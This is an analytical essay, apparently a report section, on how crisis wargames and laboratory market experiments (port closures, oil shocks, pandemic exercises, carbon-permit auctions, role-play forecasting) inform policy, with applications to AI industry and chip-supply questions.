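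The $58 billion is much harder to believe. Arnold and colleagues estimate that an unexpected one-week closure of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle 43 percent of America's container imports, would cost the economy between $65 million and $150 million a day. Scaling the higher figure up to every container port for eight days gives about $2.8 billion. That is too low for the game's scenario, because ships could not divert to other American ports and tankers would stop as well. But they also estimate that closing the two ports for three years, after a week's halt at every port, would cost only $45 billion to $70 billion a year, and the game reached a similar loss in three months.

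Part of the gap comes from the bombs and the stock market panic, which the Congressional Budget Office did not include. Another part probably comes from whose losses are counted. RFID Journal's *War Game Exposes Cargo Threat* describes the $58 billion as a cost to American companies. If an importer runs out of lamps and its customers buy American ones, another company gains some of what the importer loses, so the economy as a whole loses less than the importer does.

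Arnold and colleagues use the example of electric lighting and wiring equipment, of which about $25 million a day arrives through Los Angeles and Long Beach. In a one-week closure, some of it would come in elsewhere, cutting the loss to $16 million a day. American manufacturers would produce another $8 million a day and businesses would take $2 million from their stocks, leaving buyers short by only $6 million. A wargame with real importers and manufacturers should be good at finding these adjustments, provided the organisers update the accounts whenever a player finds another supplier.

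The real closure was also an easier test than a bomb would be, because many importers saw the dispute coming and stocked up. Crist reports that they could then manage for up to two weeks without serious trouble. Even so, estimates of the cost of a ten-day closure ranged from $467 million to $19.4 billion. Since expert estimates differed by a factor of about 40 for a closure that really happened, a single figure from a two-day game deserves little weight.

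Governments tightened port security soon afterwards, but little of this was due to the game. Countries agreed on an international security code for ships and ports in December 2002, as part of their response to the attacks of September 2001, and US Customs already had a programme for screening containers abroad. Crist treats the $58 billion as an upper limit because so many safeguards were on their way. The confusion over reopening was a more original finding, and trade statistics would not have revealed it.

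The scenario was also ahead of its time in including a series of attacks, since most research and planning still covers one event at a time. CCICADA's *MCAT Final Report* (2026), from a university centre that works for the Department of Homeland Security, concludes that American shipping can generally cope with one disruption but that several can overwhelm it.

### Oil at $161 a barrel

On 23 June 2005, nine former senior officials played a US cabinet in the exercise Oil ShockWave. The National Commission on Energy Policy organised it with Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), a group that campaigns to reduce American dependence on oil. No player represented an oil company, although former Shell strategists and oil analysts helped to build the scenario. A month later, SAFE's president, Robbie Diamond, gave Congress a full account, published in the House Committee on International Relations'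 *Terrorist Threats to Energy Security* (2005).

The half-day exercise covered seven months of story time, in three segments:

| Date in the story | Event | Daily shortfall of oil | Price per barrel | Petrol per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | $58 | $2.21 |
| 14 December 2005 | Unrest in Nigeria during a very cold winter | More than 2 million barrels | $82 | $3.31 |
| 16 January 2006 | Terrorist attacks in Saudi Arabia and Alaska | About 3.4 million barrels | $123 | $4.74 |
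| 23 June 2006 | Foreign oil workers leave Saudi Arabia | No further loss | $161 | $5.74 |

The missing oil was only about 4 percent of what the world used each day, yet the price nearly tripled, in large part because of fear. In the last segment, the price rose by $38 although no more oil was lost, because buyers knew that Saudi Arabia could no longer raise production in an emergency.

The early prices have a firmer basis than the later ones. Analysts at the investment firm Sanford C. Bernstein based the first segment's prices on a model of demand, supply and spare capacity. By the second segment, the scenario had used up all the spare capacity, so the model no longer worked and the analysts turned to historical comparisons. An economist estimated that oil at $120 would eliminate more than two million American jobs in 2007. Nobody estimated the damage at $161, because the available models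 couldn't handle a price that high.

The players spent much of their time arguing about the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of about 640 million barrels. In principle, it could have covered the largest shortfall for about six months. Players responsible for the military and security wanted to save it in case the crisis got worse. Others worried that a release would confirm how serious the crisis was and raise prices even more. The players also asked Saudi Arabia to produce more oil and China to use less. In return, Saudi Arabia demanded an end to American pressure for democracy, and China demanded an end to arms sales to Taiwan. The players refused both demands, but the organisers had written them and nobody at the table could make a better offer.

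SAFE concluded that once a disruption starts, officials have few good short-term options. The format made that conclusion likely, because the organisers recorded most of the newscasts beforehand and the players' decisions could hardly affect the price. In the Iran wargame described in the Heritage Foundation's *If Iran Provokes an Energy Crisis*, policy could change the price. Its economists first calculated a worst-case peak of $150 a barrel, an increase of $85. They then reran the model with the players' recommended policies, and the peak fell to $75. Officials who attended both games would have received opposite advice about whether a crisis response is worth much, largely because the organisers handled adjudication differently.

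### Oil prices in a real war

Oil did reach $147 a barrel in 2008, but growing demand from China drove the increase, without a terrorist attack or a closed strait. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 is a closer test. The Rutgers Bloustein School describes the near-complete closure of the Strait of Hormuz as the most severe disruption of oil supply in modern history.

About 21 million barrels a day normally pass through the strait, roughly six times the shortfall in Oil ShockWave. Diamond's *Lessons from 20 Years of Oil Crisis Simulations* (The National Interest, 2026) puts oil at about $113 a barrel six weeks into the war. Even before adjusting for inflation, the game's price increase for each barrel lost was clearly far too steep for 2026, though the April price may not have been the peak and some Gulf oil can leave by pipeline.

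Trouble in one region does raise prices everywhere, as it did in the game. The United States now produces more than 21 million barrels a day and exports more than it imports, yet American drivers paid more for petrol. "Energy independence" gave officials less control over supply than the phrase suggests. They could count on having enough oil in the country, but they couldn't keep its price down, because private producers sell at the world price.

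It is hard to say that anyone acted because of the game. Diamond points to the stronger fuel-efficiency standards of 2007, which SAFE's council of business and military leaders promoted and the government has recently eliminated. He credits most of the growth in production to new drilling technology and private ownership of mineral rights. Common Dreams (2011) reported that a former Shell chief executive played a cabinet official in a 2011 rerun, and that the group again favoured more American drilling. According to Townhall, an audience member who had also watched the first game observed that the players had reached the same consensus six years earlier.

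Oil ShockWave's basic warning was largely familiar already. At the hearing recorded in the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Shock and Oil* (2007), Representative James Sensenbrenner doubted that the results would surprise many Americans. The International Energy Agency was already publishing advice on high oil prices in 2005. The game was more useful for showing that experienced officials could not agree on when to open the reserve, which they could have settled beforehand.

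### Masks, vaccines and emergency powers

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations in health care and public health. The scenario was a new strain of bird flu that spreads easily between people. According to HuffPost, the virus starts in China, travels with tourists, and threatens to make 110 million Americans ill.

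HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) warns that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials for almost everything it would need, including vaccines, syringes and N95 masks. Imports would not fill the gap because every country would want the same goods. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately to secure supplies, but it did not have the money and would have to ask Congress for it. During the wait, other countries would buy the available supplies, and vaccine production would be delayed.

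Federal players were also unsure when and how they could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. In a shortage, these orders change who gets the goods but don't increase the supply. If a factory makes 100 boxes of masks a day and the government claims 60 for hospitals, only 40 are left for care homes and other buyers. Making more masks requires new machinery, which manufacturers may hesitate to buy unless someone promises to keep ordering masks after the emergency.

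The warning proved correct within months. In 2020, demand for protective equipment rose as global supply chains broke down, and the national stockpile quickly ran low. The virus was a coronavirus rather than influenza, but this made little difference to the demand for masks. The government worked with large companies and used the Defense Production Act to increase output (National Defense University, 2021).

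HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. Some of them came too late to be useful. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) dates from October, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the new virus on 30 December, which was too soon afterward for anyone to have built a mask industry. Officials could, however, have written clear instructions for using the Defense Production Act, since writing them would have cost almost nothing.

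Experts knew about the shortages without a game. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that officials and specialists had warned for decades that poor planning would hamper the response to a new disease. The exercise added detail about confusion within the government. For instance, HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency both sent briefings to the White House, and people couldn't tell which was official. The exercise revealed less about the market, and its main findings hardly cover how a mask manufacturer would choose between a hospital, a state and a foreign government offering twice the price.

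### Fifteen leaders at one table

Event 201 gave business leaders a more prominent role. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held it in New York on 18 October 2019. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health acted as an emergency board during a pandemic caused by a fictional coronavirus. Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* lists their four topics as medical supplies, trade and travel, finance, and communication. The exercise lasted three and a half hours, which left less than an hour for each topic.

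Event 201's choice of a coronavirus looked prophetic a few months later, but it is poor evidence of foresight because a pandemic exercise has to pick some virus and several kinds were plausible. Eric Toner of Johns Hopkins told Contagion, in *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, that the centre's exercises are primarily educational, and Event 201 is best understood that way.

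Afterwards, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners called for unprecedented cooperation between governments, international organisations and companies. Governments did need companies' help in 2020. But the board in the exercise only gave advice, so its business members never had to choose between cooperating and making money. Organisers could have forced that choice by giving each company a stock of goods and letting the other players bid for it.

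### From ports and masks to AI

An official who suspends an AI model after a major cyberattack could struggle to restore it, just as the players who closed the ports struggled to reopen them. A developer can cut off access within hours, and every business with a product built on the model loses access at once. Restoring it requires someone with the authority to do so and a test the model must pass. The port players settled their inspection rules on the tenth day of the crisis. Governments and developers could agree on a restart test in advance, and players in a game would quickly find out whether they had.

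Recovery would be different from recovery at a port, because a restored model has no backlog like the ships waiting outside a reopened port. Many customers could also switch to a competitor the same day if it had enough computing power. Suppose the industry can serve 100 units of demand, customers use 80, and the suspended company accounts for 40 percent of both. Its customers need 32 units, but its competitors have only 12 to spare, so 20 units go unserved.

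New data centres couldn't be built in time to help, but the suspended company's own would be idle, and many could soon run a competitor's model, whereas a closed port can't be used in another city. The practical obstacles would be commercial. The competitor might not trust a rival's staff with its model, and the suspended company might prefer to leave its machines idle and press the government to lift the ban. Officials who assume that computing power will move to wherever it is needed would be overestimating their control, much as the players did in the port game.

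The shortage of masks is a better guide to a shortage of advanced chips. A government could claim the first chips from the production line for its own agencies, but hospitals and small companies would then wait longer. This could help the military's suppliers but damage the civilian market that pays for the next generation of chips. Expanding production would take too long to help in the same crisis.

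Prices could also rise before any chips were lost, as oil prices did in the last segment of Oil ShockWave. If a threat to Taiwan led every cloud company to order a year's supply early, smaller buyers would face a shortage even while TSMC's factories ran normally. The government could keep a reserve of chips, but unlike oil, they would quickly become outdated. Computing time can't be stored. As a partial substitute, a company can keep a copy of an open-weight model for emergencies, though it still needs machines to run it.

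Officials may also find that lifting a ban doesn't bring customers back. After terrorists attacked the oil tanker Limburg off Yemen in October 2002, insurers tripled their premiums for ships calling at Yemeni ports, to as much as $300,000 per vessel. The government tried to set up a guarantee against losses, but some shipping lines dropped Yemen anyway. Crist reports that monthly traffic at its terminals fell from 43,000 standard containers in September to 3,000 in November. Insurers are already wary of AI, so even after the government declared a model safe, a hospital might keep it switched off until an insurer agreed to cover another failure.

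## Laboratory markets that tested policy before it was adopted

Each of the port, oil and pandemic exercises followed a single story, so nobody could tell how much a different rule would have changed the outcome. Economists study such questions with laboratory markets, in which people trade under fixed rules and usually earn money according to how well they do. Players can't invent moves and no umpire decides the outcome, but the organisers can run the same market dozens of times, change one rule in half of the runs and compare the results.

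Some of the best examples are laboratory markets for pollution permits. A government that creates a permit market has to guess how companies will behave in it, much as officials would have to guess how AI companies would respond to a purchase fund.

### Power companies under a carbon cap

California opened a cap-and-trade carbon market in 2013. In such a market, the government issues a limited number of permits, and a company needs one for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. *Carbon in the Classroom* (Thurber and Wolak, 2013) describes a game in which teams of Stanford business students ran California's power companies under a cap strict enough to make permits expensive.

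Each team owned power plants and started with some free permits. It offered electricity to a wholesale market, traded permits with the other teams, and could use contracts that fixed the price of power in advance. The teams competed to earn the highest returns.

Every team came to prefer expensive permits, even those whose plants emitted the most. In a wholesale market, the last plant needed to meet demand sets the price that every plant receives. Suppose a company generates 100 megawatt-hours, half from a dam with no emissions and half from a coal plant that emits a tonne per megawatt-hour, while the plant that sets the price emits 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If the permit price rises by $10 a tonne, the electricity price rises by $6 a megawatt-hour. The company takes in $600 more and its emissions cost it $500 more, so its profit rises by $100. If it gets 20 of its permits free, its profit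 rises by $300.

Teams used their market power as buyers and sellers of permits, and the permit price finished far above the competitive level. Electricity prices also rose sharply. Hardly anyone traded permits until just before the final deadline, when teams rushed to trade and failed to complete several deals in time. All the teams wanted to keep information about the permit market from the public.

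Thurber and Wolak concluded from the game that regulators should make permit trading more transparent, set minimum and maximum prices, and limit how many permits one company can hold. California's real market has not tested the game's findings about scarcity, because permits there sold at or near the official minimum price for the first five years.

A later version of the game added the certificates that California's electricity retailers must buy to show that some of their power is renewable. *How to Keep Green Policies from Crashing the Electricity Grid*, from Stanford's Program on Energy and Sustainable Development, reports that one team cornered the certificates and charged extremely high prices to retailers that still needed them near the deadline. Wolak makes an argument there that is also the best one for a wargame: real markets are too complex for a mathematical model, but clever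 players reveal failures nobody expected.

The advice on holding limits shows that finding a failure is easier than testing a remedy. *Elements of Emission Market Design* (Shobe, Holt and Huetteman, 2014) reports experiments on California's actual limits. Under tight limits, traders saved far fewer permits for later, so they had less to trade when conditions changed, and prices swung more. California's reserve of extra permits did not solve the problem. Shobe, Holt and Huetteman warn that the limits may make market manipulation more likely, although California introduced them to prevent it. On this question, their result deserves more weight than the classroom game's because they tested the rule itself.

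### A carbon tax against a cap

*An Experimental Comparison of Carbon Pricing Under Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (Davis, Thurber and Wolak, 2020) reports a controlled experiment based on the Stanford game. Companies paid a fixed tax on each tonne of carbon in some of the 160 games and needed permits under a cap in the others.

Each game had eight players, and each player owned two coal units, four gas units and two wind units. A game had four rounds and lasted about 23 minutes. In every round, players set a price for the output of each coal and gas unit before they knew how much wind there would be. They could also buy new wind units, which started working a round later. Under the cap, players traded permits before each round and once more at the end, when each player paid $400 for every tonne not covered by a permit.

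To make the two policies comparable, Davis and colleagues simulated a tax of $127 a tonne 250,000 times, found that emissions averaged 32,697 tonnes, and set the cap at that level. They also compared games with the same expected carbon price and games with the same expected emissions. Emissions were no lower under the cap, but in every comparison electricity cost 38.5 to 52.6 percent more and companies produced 2.5 to 4 percent less of it.

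In the games with a cap, emissions from coal and the dirtiest gas units were 15 to 33 percent higher than under the tax, which cancelled out the benefit of producing less electricity. This happened mostly because players disagreed about what a permit would be worth. Suppose a coal unit costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and emits one tonne, while a gas unit costs $70 and emits 0.4 tonnes. At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, coal costs $130 and gas $110, so the gas unit should run first. But if the coal unit's owner expects permits to cost only $50, she offers her power at $80 and runs ahead of the gas. A tax prevents this mistake because everyone knows the price.

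Davis and colleagues found little evidence that companies jointly used the permit market to raise electricity prices, although market power had mattered a great deal in the classroom game. The difference may come from how they designed the later market. Its coal and gas units could produce 24,000 megawatt-hours when demand was about 17,000, so no company was indispensable. The designer's choice of how much each company owns therefore determines much of the result.

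The size of the price difference probably wouldn't carry over to a real market, where companies have years to learn and can watch permit prices every day. Real companies do misjudge the value of permits, though. Prices in the European Union's carbon market dropped steeply in spring 2006, when new data showed that emissions had been lower than expected.

### Five ways to sell a permit

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in ten states from Maryland to Maine, is the clearest case of governments commissioning experiments before settling their rules. Earlier schemes had given most permits away, but the RGGI states planned to auction most of theirs, and they hired economists from Resources for the Future, the University of Virginia and the California Institute of Technology to recommend a method (Maryland Department of the Environment, 2008).

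*Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*, a draft report by Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2007), describes their first experiments. Twelve undergraduates at a time played power companies bidding for 60 permits. Half the companies needed one permit to run a unit of capacity, like a gas plant, and half needed two, like a coal plant. Their product sold for 12. A gas company with production costs of 5 therefore valued a permit at 7, while a coal company with the same costs would have valued each of its two permits at 3.5. Because the economists set these values, they knew what the permits should have sold for, which nobody can know in a real auction.

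They tested five formats. The table also includes prices from later sessions in which bidders could discuss their plans.

| Format | How it works | Revenue, as a share of the permits' highest possible value | Average price when bidders could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | One sealed bid; all winners pay the highest losing bid | 77% | $2.77 |
| Pay as bid | One sealed bid; winners pay what they bid | 76% | $2.83 |
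| Rising clock | The price rises until bidders want no more than is for sale | 71% | $2.29 |
| Clock with a sealed final round | The clock stops early, then bidders make final offers | 72% | Not tested |
| Falling price | The price drops until bidders have bought everything | 75% | Not tested |

Competitive bidding would have raised about 79 percent. Under all five formats, the permits went largely to the companies that valued them most, and further analysis found no significant difference in revenue between the three main formats. If the economists had stopped there, the states could reasonably have chosen whichever format was easiest to run.

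In the draft, Burtraw and colleagues recommended a clock auction with a sealed final round for the first sale of each batch of permits. By October they had changed their minds, and in the final version they recommended quarterly sealed-bid auctions with a uniform price, a minimum price for the states' permits, and a rule that nobody could buy more than 33 percent of the permits in one auction.

The region's grid operators, ISO New England and the New York Independent System Operator (2007), objected. They argued in comments to the RGGI board that the economists had tested an unusual clock auction, in which bidders did not learn how far demand exceeded supply. They also thought collusion was about as likely in either format. The objection was fair. In an addendum, Holt, Shobe and colleagues (2008), in *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emissions Allowances*, admitted that their warning about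 collusion had come from other people's research and that their own experiments had not directly supported it. They then reported new experiments that did support it.

### When bidders could talk

*Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) gives the full results, from sessions with 324 students in all. For the new sessions, the team cut the number of bidders to six and permits to 30. Each group took part in 12 auctions instead of eight and kept the same costs throughout. Bidders could save permits and trade them after each auction. Half of the groups could also use a chat room.

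These changes made it easier to keep prices down, and the clock auction now raised the least money even when nobody could talk. With chat, the average clock price fell to $2.29, whereas competition would have produced a little over $3.50. Of the 72 clock auctions with chat, 38 percent ended immediately, at the minimum price of $2.00.

Collusion is simpler in a clock auction than in a sealed-bid auction because bidders have to agree only on quantities, not on prices as well. If six companies bidding for 30 permits each ask for eight, demand is 48 and the price rises. If they each ask for five, demand equals supply and the auction ends at the minimum price. One student promised the others that cooperating would be "5X faster" and make them all much more money.

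Bidders traded permits afterwards at prices closer to the competitive level, so the permits still ended up with companies that could use them well. The government lost the most, because it sold permits at $2.29 that companies then resold to each other for more.

Holt and colleagues also tested the grid operators' suggestion to tell bidders the total demand after each round, which supporters of clock auctions expect to help the price adjust when conditions change. When they raised the value of permits without warning halfway through a series, bidders who were told total demand did no better at finding the new price than those who weren't, and some groups used the information to hold back demand.

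### What the states adopted

The states chose a single round of sealed bids with a uniform price for their first auction, in September 2008, and kept the option of switching to a rising-price format later (Giberson, *RGGI Picks Uniform-Price Sealed-Bid Auction Design for First Regional CO2 Auction*). *How Should Emissions Allowance Auctions Be Designed*, a Resources for the Future essay based on the team's work, describes the design as largely consistent with the recommendations.

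Despite this agreement, it is hard to establish how much the experiments influenced the states. The states set out their main auction features in March 2008, before the team's addendum with the chat results, which is dated 8 April. Officials may have seen those results earlier, since a New York state agency was paying for the research. But the published evidence available when they chose was the first set of experiments, which had found little difference between the formats, and the team's reading of earlier studies.

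Permit prices in the real market were often low after it started in 2009. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2017) note in *Expanding the Toolkit* that the low prices led to important changes at the scheme's first review. Permits are also cheap when the government issues more than companies need, so low prices don't show that the auction failed. The experiments compared ways of selling a fixed number of permits. The states also had to decide how many to issue, and classroom experiments couldn't settle that because it depended on fuel prices and electricity demand years ahead.

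Before the US Federal Communications Commission began auctioning radio spectrum licences in 1994, economists at the California Institute of Technology ran trial auctions to look for flaws in the rules and the bidding software. The format let companies bid on many different licences over many rounds. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) team later tested a loose imitation of it for emissions permits and dropped it after finding that it took more than five times as many rounds as a simple clock auction. Such a test took an afternoon and required paying only a few students.

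### Students, small stakes and simple rules

Critics of laboratory markets object that the players are students, that they have little at stake, and that real markets have more complicated rules. Wargames also face the question of whether students can stand in for experts. Thirty staff members of the California Public Utilities Commission played power companies in Stanford's electricity game at the *Game-Based Workshop* of the university's Program on Energy and Sustainable Development. But the workshop was training, and it doesn't show whether regulators play differently from students.

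The stakes were small. Players in the tax experiment earned between $8 and $18, and each person's pay depended on the combined results of a team of four, so a careless decision cost a player very little. The usual reply is that people try hard if they understand the game and earn more by playing well. Davis and colleagues gave their players about three hours of training. In the permit experiments, bidders owed a penalty for missing permits in only 5 of 144 compliance periods, which suggests that they were paying attention.

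Small stakes matter more for the results on collusion. A student who proposes a price agreement in a chat room risks nothing, while an executive risks prosecution. But the executive also has far more to gain, and people from the power industry meet regularly to discuss the grid. The experiments therefore can't show how often real bidders will collude. They are more reliable for judging which format makes collusion easiest, because students faced the same temptation in each.

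The criticism about simple rules has the best support, from the permit experiments themselves. The first, simpler setting showed no significant difference between the three main formats. The clock auction's weakness appeared only after the team cut the number of bidders, kept their costs the same from one auction to the next, and let them save and resell permits. Burtraw and colleagues reply in their draft that copying the real market exactly would give a false impression of precision, since nobody knows what permits are worth to each company. They prefer to vary the conditions and see whether the result holds. That is a good reply as long as they vary the conditions that matter, which they had not yet done in 2007.

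Two real auctions resemble the laboratory results. Before an Austrian sale of mobile spectrum, Telekom Austria announced that it would be satisfied with two of the 12 blocks if its five rivals behaved similarly. Bidding stopped after a couple of rounds, and each company got two. In Virginia's 2004 clock auction of permits for nitrogen oxides, a large bidder kept reducing its request slightly, apparently to find where the price would stop rising. Holt and colleagues, who describe both cases, think this bidder would have ended the auction sooner if it had known the total demand. They chose the two cases because they fit the laboratory results, but the bidders were professionals with a lot of money at stake.

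### Which questions about AI are narrow enough

A laboratory market can test an AI policy if the experimenters can list the companies' choices and put a price on each result. A fixed purchase fund for a secure model, as in the earlier invented example, meets that condition. Companies in half of the groups would share the fund, and companies in the other half would receive a fixed price for each unit of secure work. The tax experiment gives a reason to expect different results, because a company that shares a fund has to guess its rivals' choices to estimate what its own work will earn, just as the power companies had to guess the price of a permit.

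The same experiment could include investment. Stanford's players bought wind units that arrived a round later, and AI companies could buy data centres the same way, with a longer delay. Thurber, Passow and colleagues (2022), in *Game-based Investigation of Standardized Forward Contracting for Long-term Resource Adequacy*, used a game to compare two ways of keeping enough power plants available, one of which has retailers contract for electricity in advance. An agency that promises to buy a secure model two years ahead would similarly want to know whether the promise leads companies to build more.

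Auctions of computing time could also be tested in the laboratory. Suppose a government owns a large data centre and sells time on it to AI developers. The permit experiments would be a good starting point, but their results might not carry over. Computing time can't be saved for later, so a company that bids low and loses may have to delay a model, which should make collusion riskier. But a large developer might buy time just to keep it from a rival. To reproduce that motive, the experimenters would have to reduce a player's payoff when a rival gains.

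Experiments with chat rooms could help officials write the antitrust guidance that Gertz and Kilcrease propose. An experimenter could let some groups discuss only safety standards before they set their prices, let others discuss anything, and keep the rest silent. If prices rose in the safety-only groups, officials would have reason to want a monitor present when companies discuss safety. Burtraw and colleagues point out that a power company can disguise an appeal to bid less as concern for the environment. An AI company could just as easily present an agreement to release fewer models as concern for safety.

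A threat of nationalisation belongs in a wargame rather than a laboratory market. A company might sue, move its staff abroad, lobby Congress, publish its model or offer the government a board seat. The experimenters would have to choose which of these responses to allow and decide what control of the company is worth to its founder, and those decisions would largely determine the result. A developer's refusal of a military contract on principle belongs in a wargame for the same reason.

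### Turning an experiment into payoff rules

An experiment can still supply some of the numbers for a wargame. It would be most useful for simulating companies that no player controls, such as a dozen smaller suppliers that might respond to a purchase fund while the players argue about mergers and export rules.

Suppose economists run the fund experiment with 60 groups of three people. Of the 30 groups that share a fund, 18 produce enough secure work to meet the government's target, compared with 27 of the 30 that receive a fixed price. In the wargame, an official who offers these suppliers a fund would succeed on a roll of 1 to 6 on a ten-sided die, while a fixed price would succeed on 1 to 9. The umpire would no longer have to guess the odds, and anyone who doubts them could check the experiment.

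The odds would still be rough, because with 30 groups a success rate of 60 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 80 percent. The organisers should replay the turn with the fund succeeding on 1 to 4 and again on 1 to 8. If the official would choose the same policy each time, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If the choice changes, more groups would be worth paying for. At about $30 a person, 60 groups would cost $5,400 in payments, plus staff and software. Wolak and his colleagues spent a year programming their game, so the software could easily cost more than the players.

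The table of odds would stop being valid once players changed something the experiment had held fixed. If two suppliers merged, three-person groups would no longer represent the market. Organisers could look for such changes in a trial session of the wargame and then test the most common ones in the laboratory. For example, if the companies in the trial secretly agreed to do as little secure work as possible, the economists could give half their groups a chat room and measure how often such agreements held.

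## Do players decide as the real people would?

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its remaining state electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private generator, wanted to know how the new competitors would behave, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they believed about the market. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) quotes Contact's head of electricity trading as saying that the exercise "had already foretold the future", as the company later learned to its detriment.

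This is one manager's recollection, but it shows how easily a sponsor can reject a game because its result contradicts what he already thinks. A wargame can inform policy only if the person playing a chief executive or a minister chooses roughly as the real one would. The fairest way to check is to have people act out real disputes and count how often they reach the same decision as the real parties. Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, did this in a series of experiments.

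### Acting out real disputes

In a simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict, and their decision serves as the forecast. Green had each player read a role and then a description of the dispute. For a pay dispute between nurses and their management, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players held meetings and private talks until they agreed or ran out of time, usually within an hour. They then chose the closest match to their decision from a list of possible outcomes.

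Other people read the same material and picked the outcome they thought most likely, a method Green calls unaided judgement. He also wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts.

Across six disputes, the role-players were right an average of 64 percent of the time (158 simulations), compared with 37 percent for the game theorists (99 forecasts) and 28 percent for people using unaided judgement (207 forecasts). Random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time.

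*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes and left out one in which the two sides never met. The table shows how often each method forecast the real decision in the remaining eight.

| Dispute | Guessing | Novices' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
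| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Alltel's bid for a rival phone company, CenturyTel | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers at a steel company, over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over water from the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
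| Nurses and their management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |
| Number of forecasts | | 354 | 101 | 105 |

Simulated interaction was the most accurate method for every dispute. The supermarket plan, the takeover and the steel plants are the closest to a game about AI companies. On those three, the role-players' accuracy averaged 58 percent. The game theorists averaged 15 percent, about half the accuracy expected from guessing.

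Few people expect this result. Green and his collaborator Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. The median estimate was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players.

A single simulation was still wrong nearly four times in ten. But Green ran at least ten simulations of each dispute, and the most common result was correct for seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast. A sponsor who wants to know how companies will respond to an offer would therefore probably learn more from ten small sessions than from one large one.

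Small sessions also cost far less than a typical analytical wargame. Green estimated that ten simulations with six players each would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to research and write the description.

Repeated sessions can also reveal a serious risk that isn't the most likely outcome. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and its journal's publisher. People using unaided judgement put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12 percent, but 42 percent of the role-plays ended in cancellation, as did the real negotiation. Someone who looked only at the most common result would have expected a deal, but a 42 percent risk was a good reason to prepare for failure.

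### Who has to be at the table

Organisers work hard to recruit real executives and officials. *No Man's Land* is hard to interpret partly because the executives and officials played each other's roles. But Green's results suggest that who plays each role may matter less than organisers think, since most of his role-players were university students.

He tested casting directly in two disputes. For some simulations of the steel company, he asked natural leaders to play the chairman and people good with numbers to play the finance director or chief planner. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups with random casting. In the nurses' dispute, two groups had experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither group had agreed after an hour and a half, although both then correctly predicted the real settlement. There were too few groups to conclude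 that experience makes no difference, but there was no sign of a large advantage.

Players' inexperience may matter more in an AI market game. Most people have some idea of what it is like to argue about pay, but a student playing the head of an AI company may not realise that losing a chip supplier could ruin the company. The private sheets would have to explain such facts, and whoever writes the sheets would have to know which ones matter.

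Interaction between the players seems to matter much more than their backgrounds. Experts often advise negotiators to imagine themselves in the other side's position, and Green and Armstrong tested this advice in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to consider nine conflicts from each party's point of view. The naval students' predictions were right 31 percent of the time and the undergraduates' 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

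A negotiator's choice depends on the last offer, which depended on the one before. Someone thinking alone has to guess the whole sequence, while role-players only have to respond to what has just happened. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that collaboration did not appear to improve accuracy, which counts against another possible explanation, that a group pools more opinions.

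Like the naval students, officials in RAND's Two Moonshots game can only imagine how a developer's rivals would react. Having a few people, even graduate students, play the rivals could improve the officials' forecasts more than another hour of discussion.

Past cases can help when there is no time for a simulation. The thesis also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters draw systematically on similar past conflicts, and these forecasts were right 45 percent of the time.

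### Objections and replies

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published Green's first study with several commentaries. Armstrong's is the most favourable, but he was not neutral. He had supplied much of the data and, with the editor's permission, had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns.

Some reviewers thought there were too few participants. Armstrong replied that the game theorists were forecasting other people's behaviour, and that surveys of experts usually need only five to 20 people. Another reviewer objected that the procedures varied, for example in how much time people had. Armstrong considered the variation an advantage, because a result that holds across different procedures is less likely to depend on any one of them.

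The choice of disputes is a more serious problem. Researchers may prefer interesting cases, which are often the ones that people judge badly. Armstrong found that role-playing cut errors by about half both in the three disputes that were easiest to judge unaided and in the three that were hardest. This makes a bias toward difficult cases less likely, but six disputes is a very small sample.

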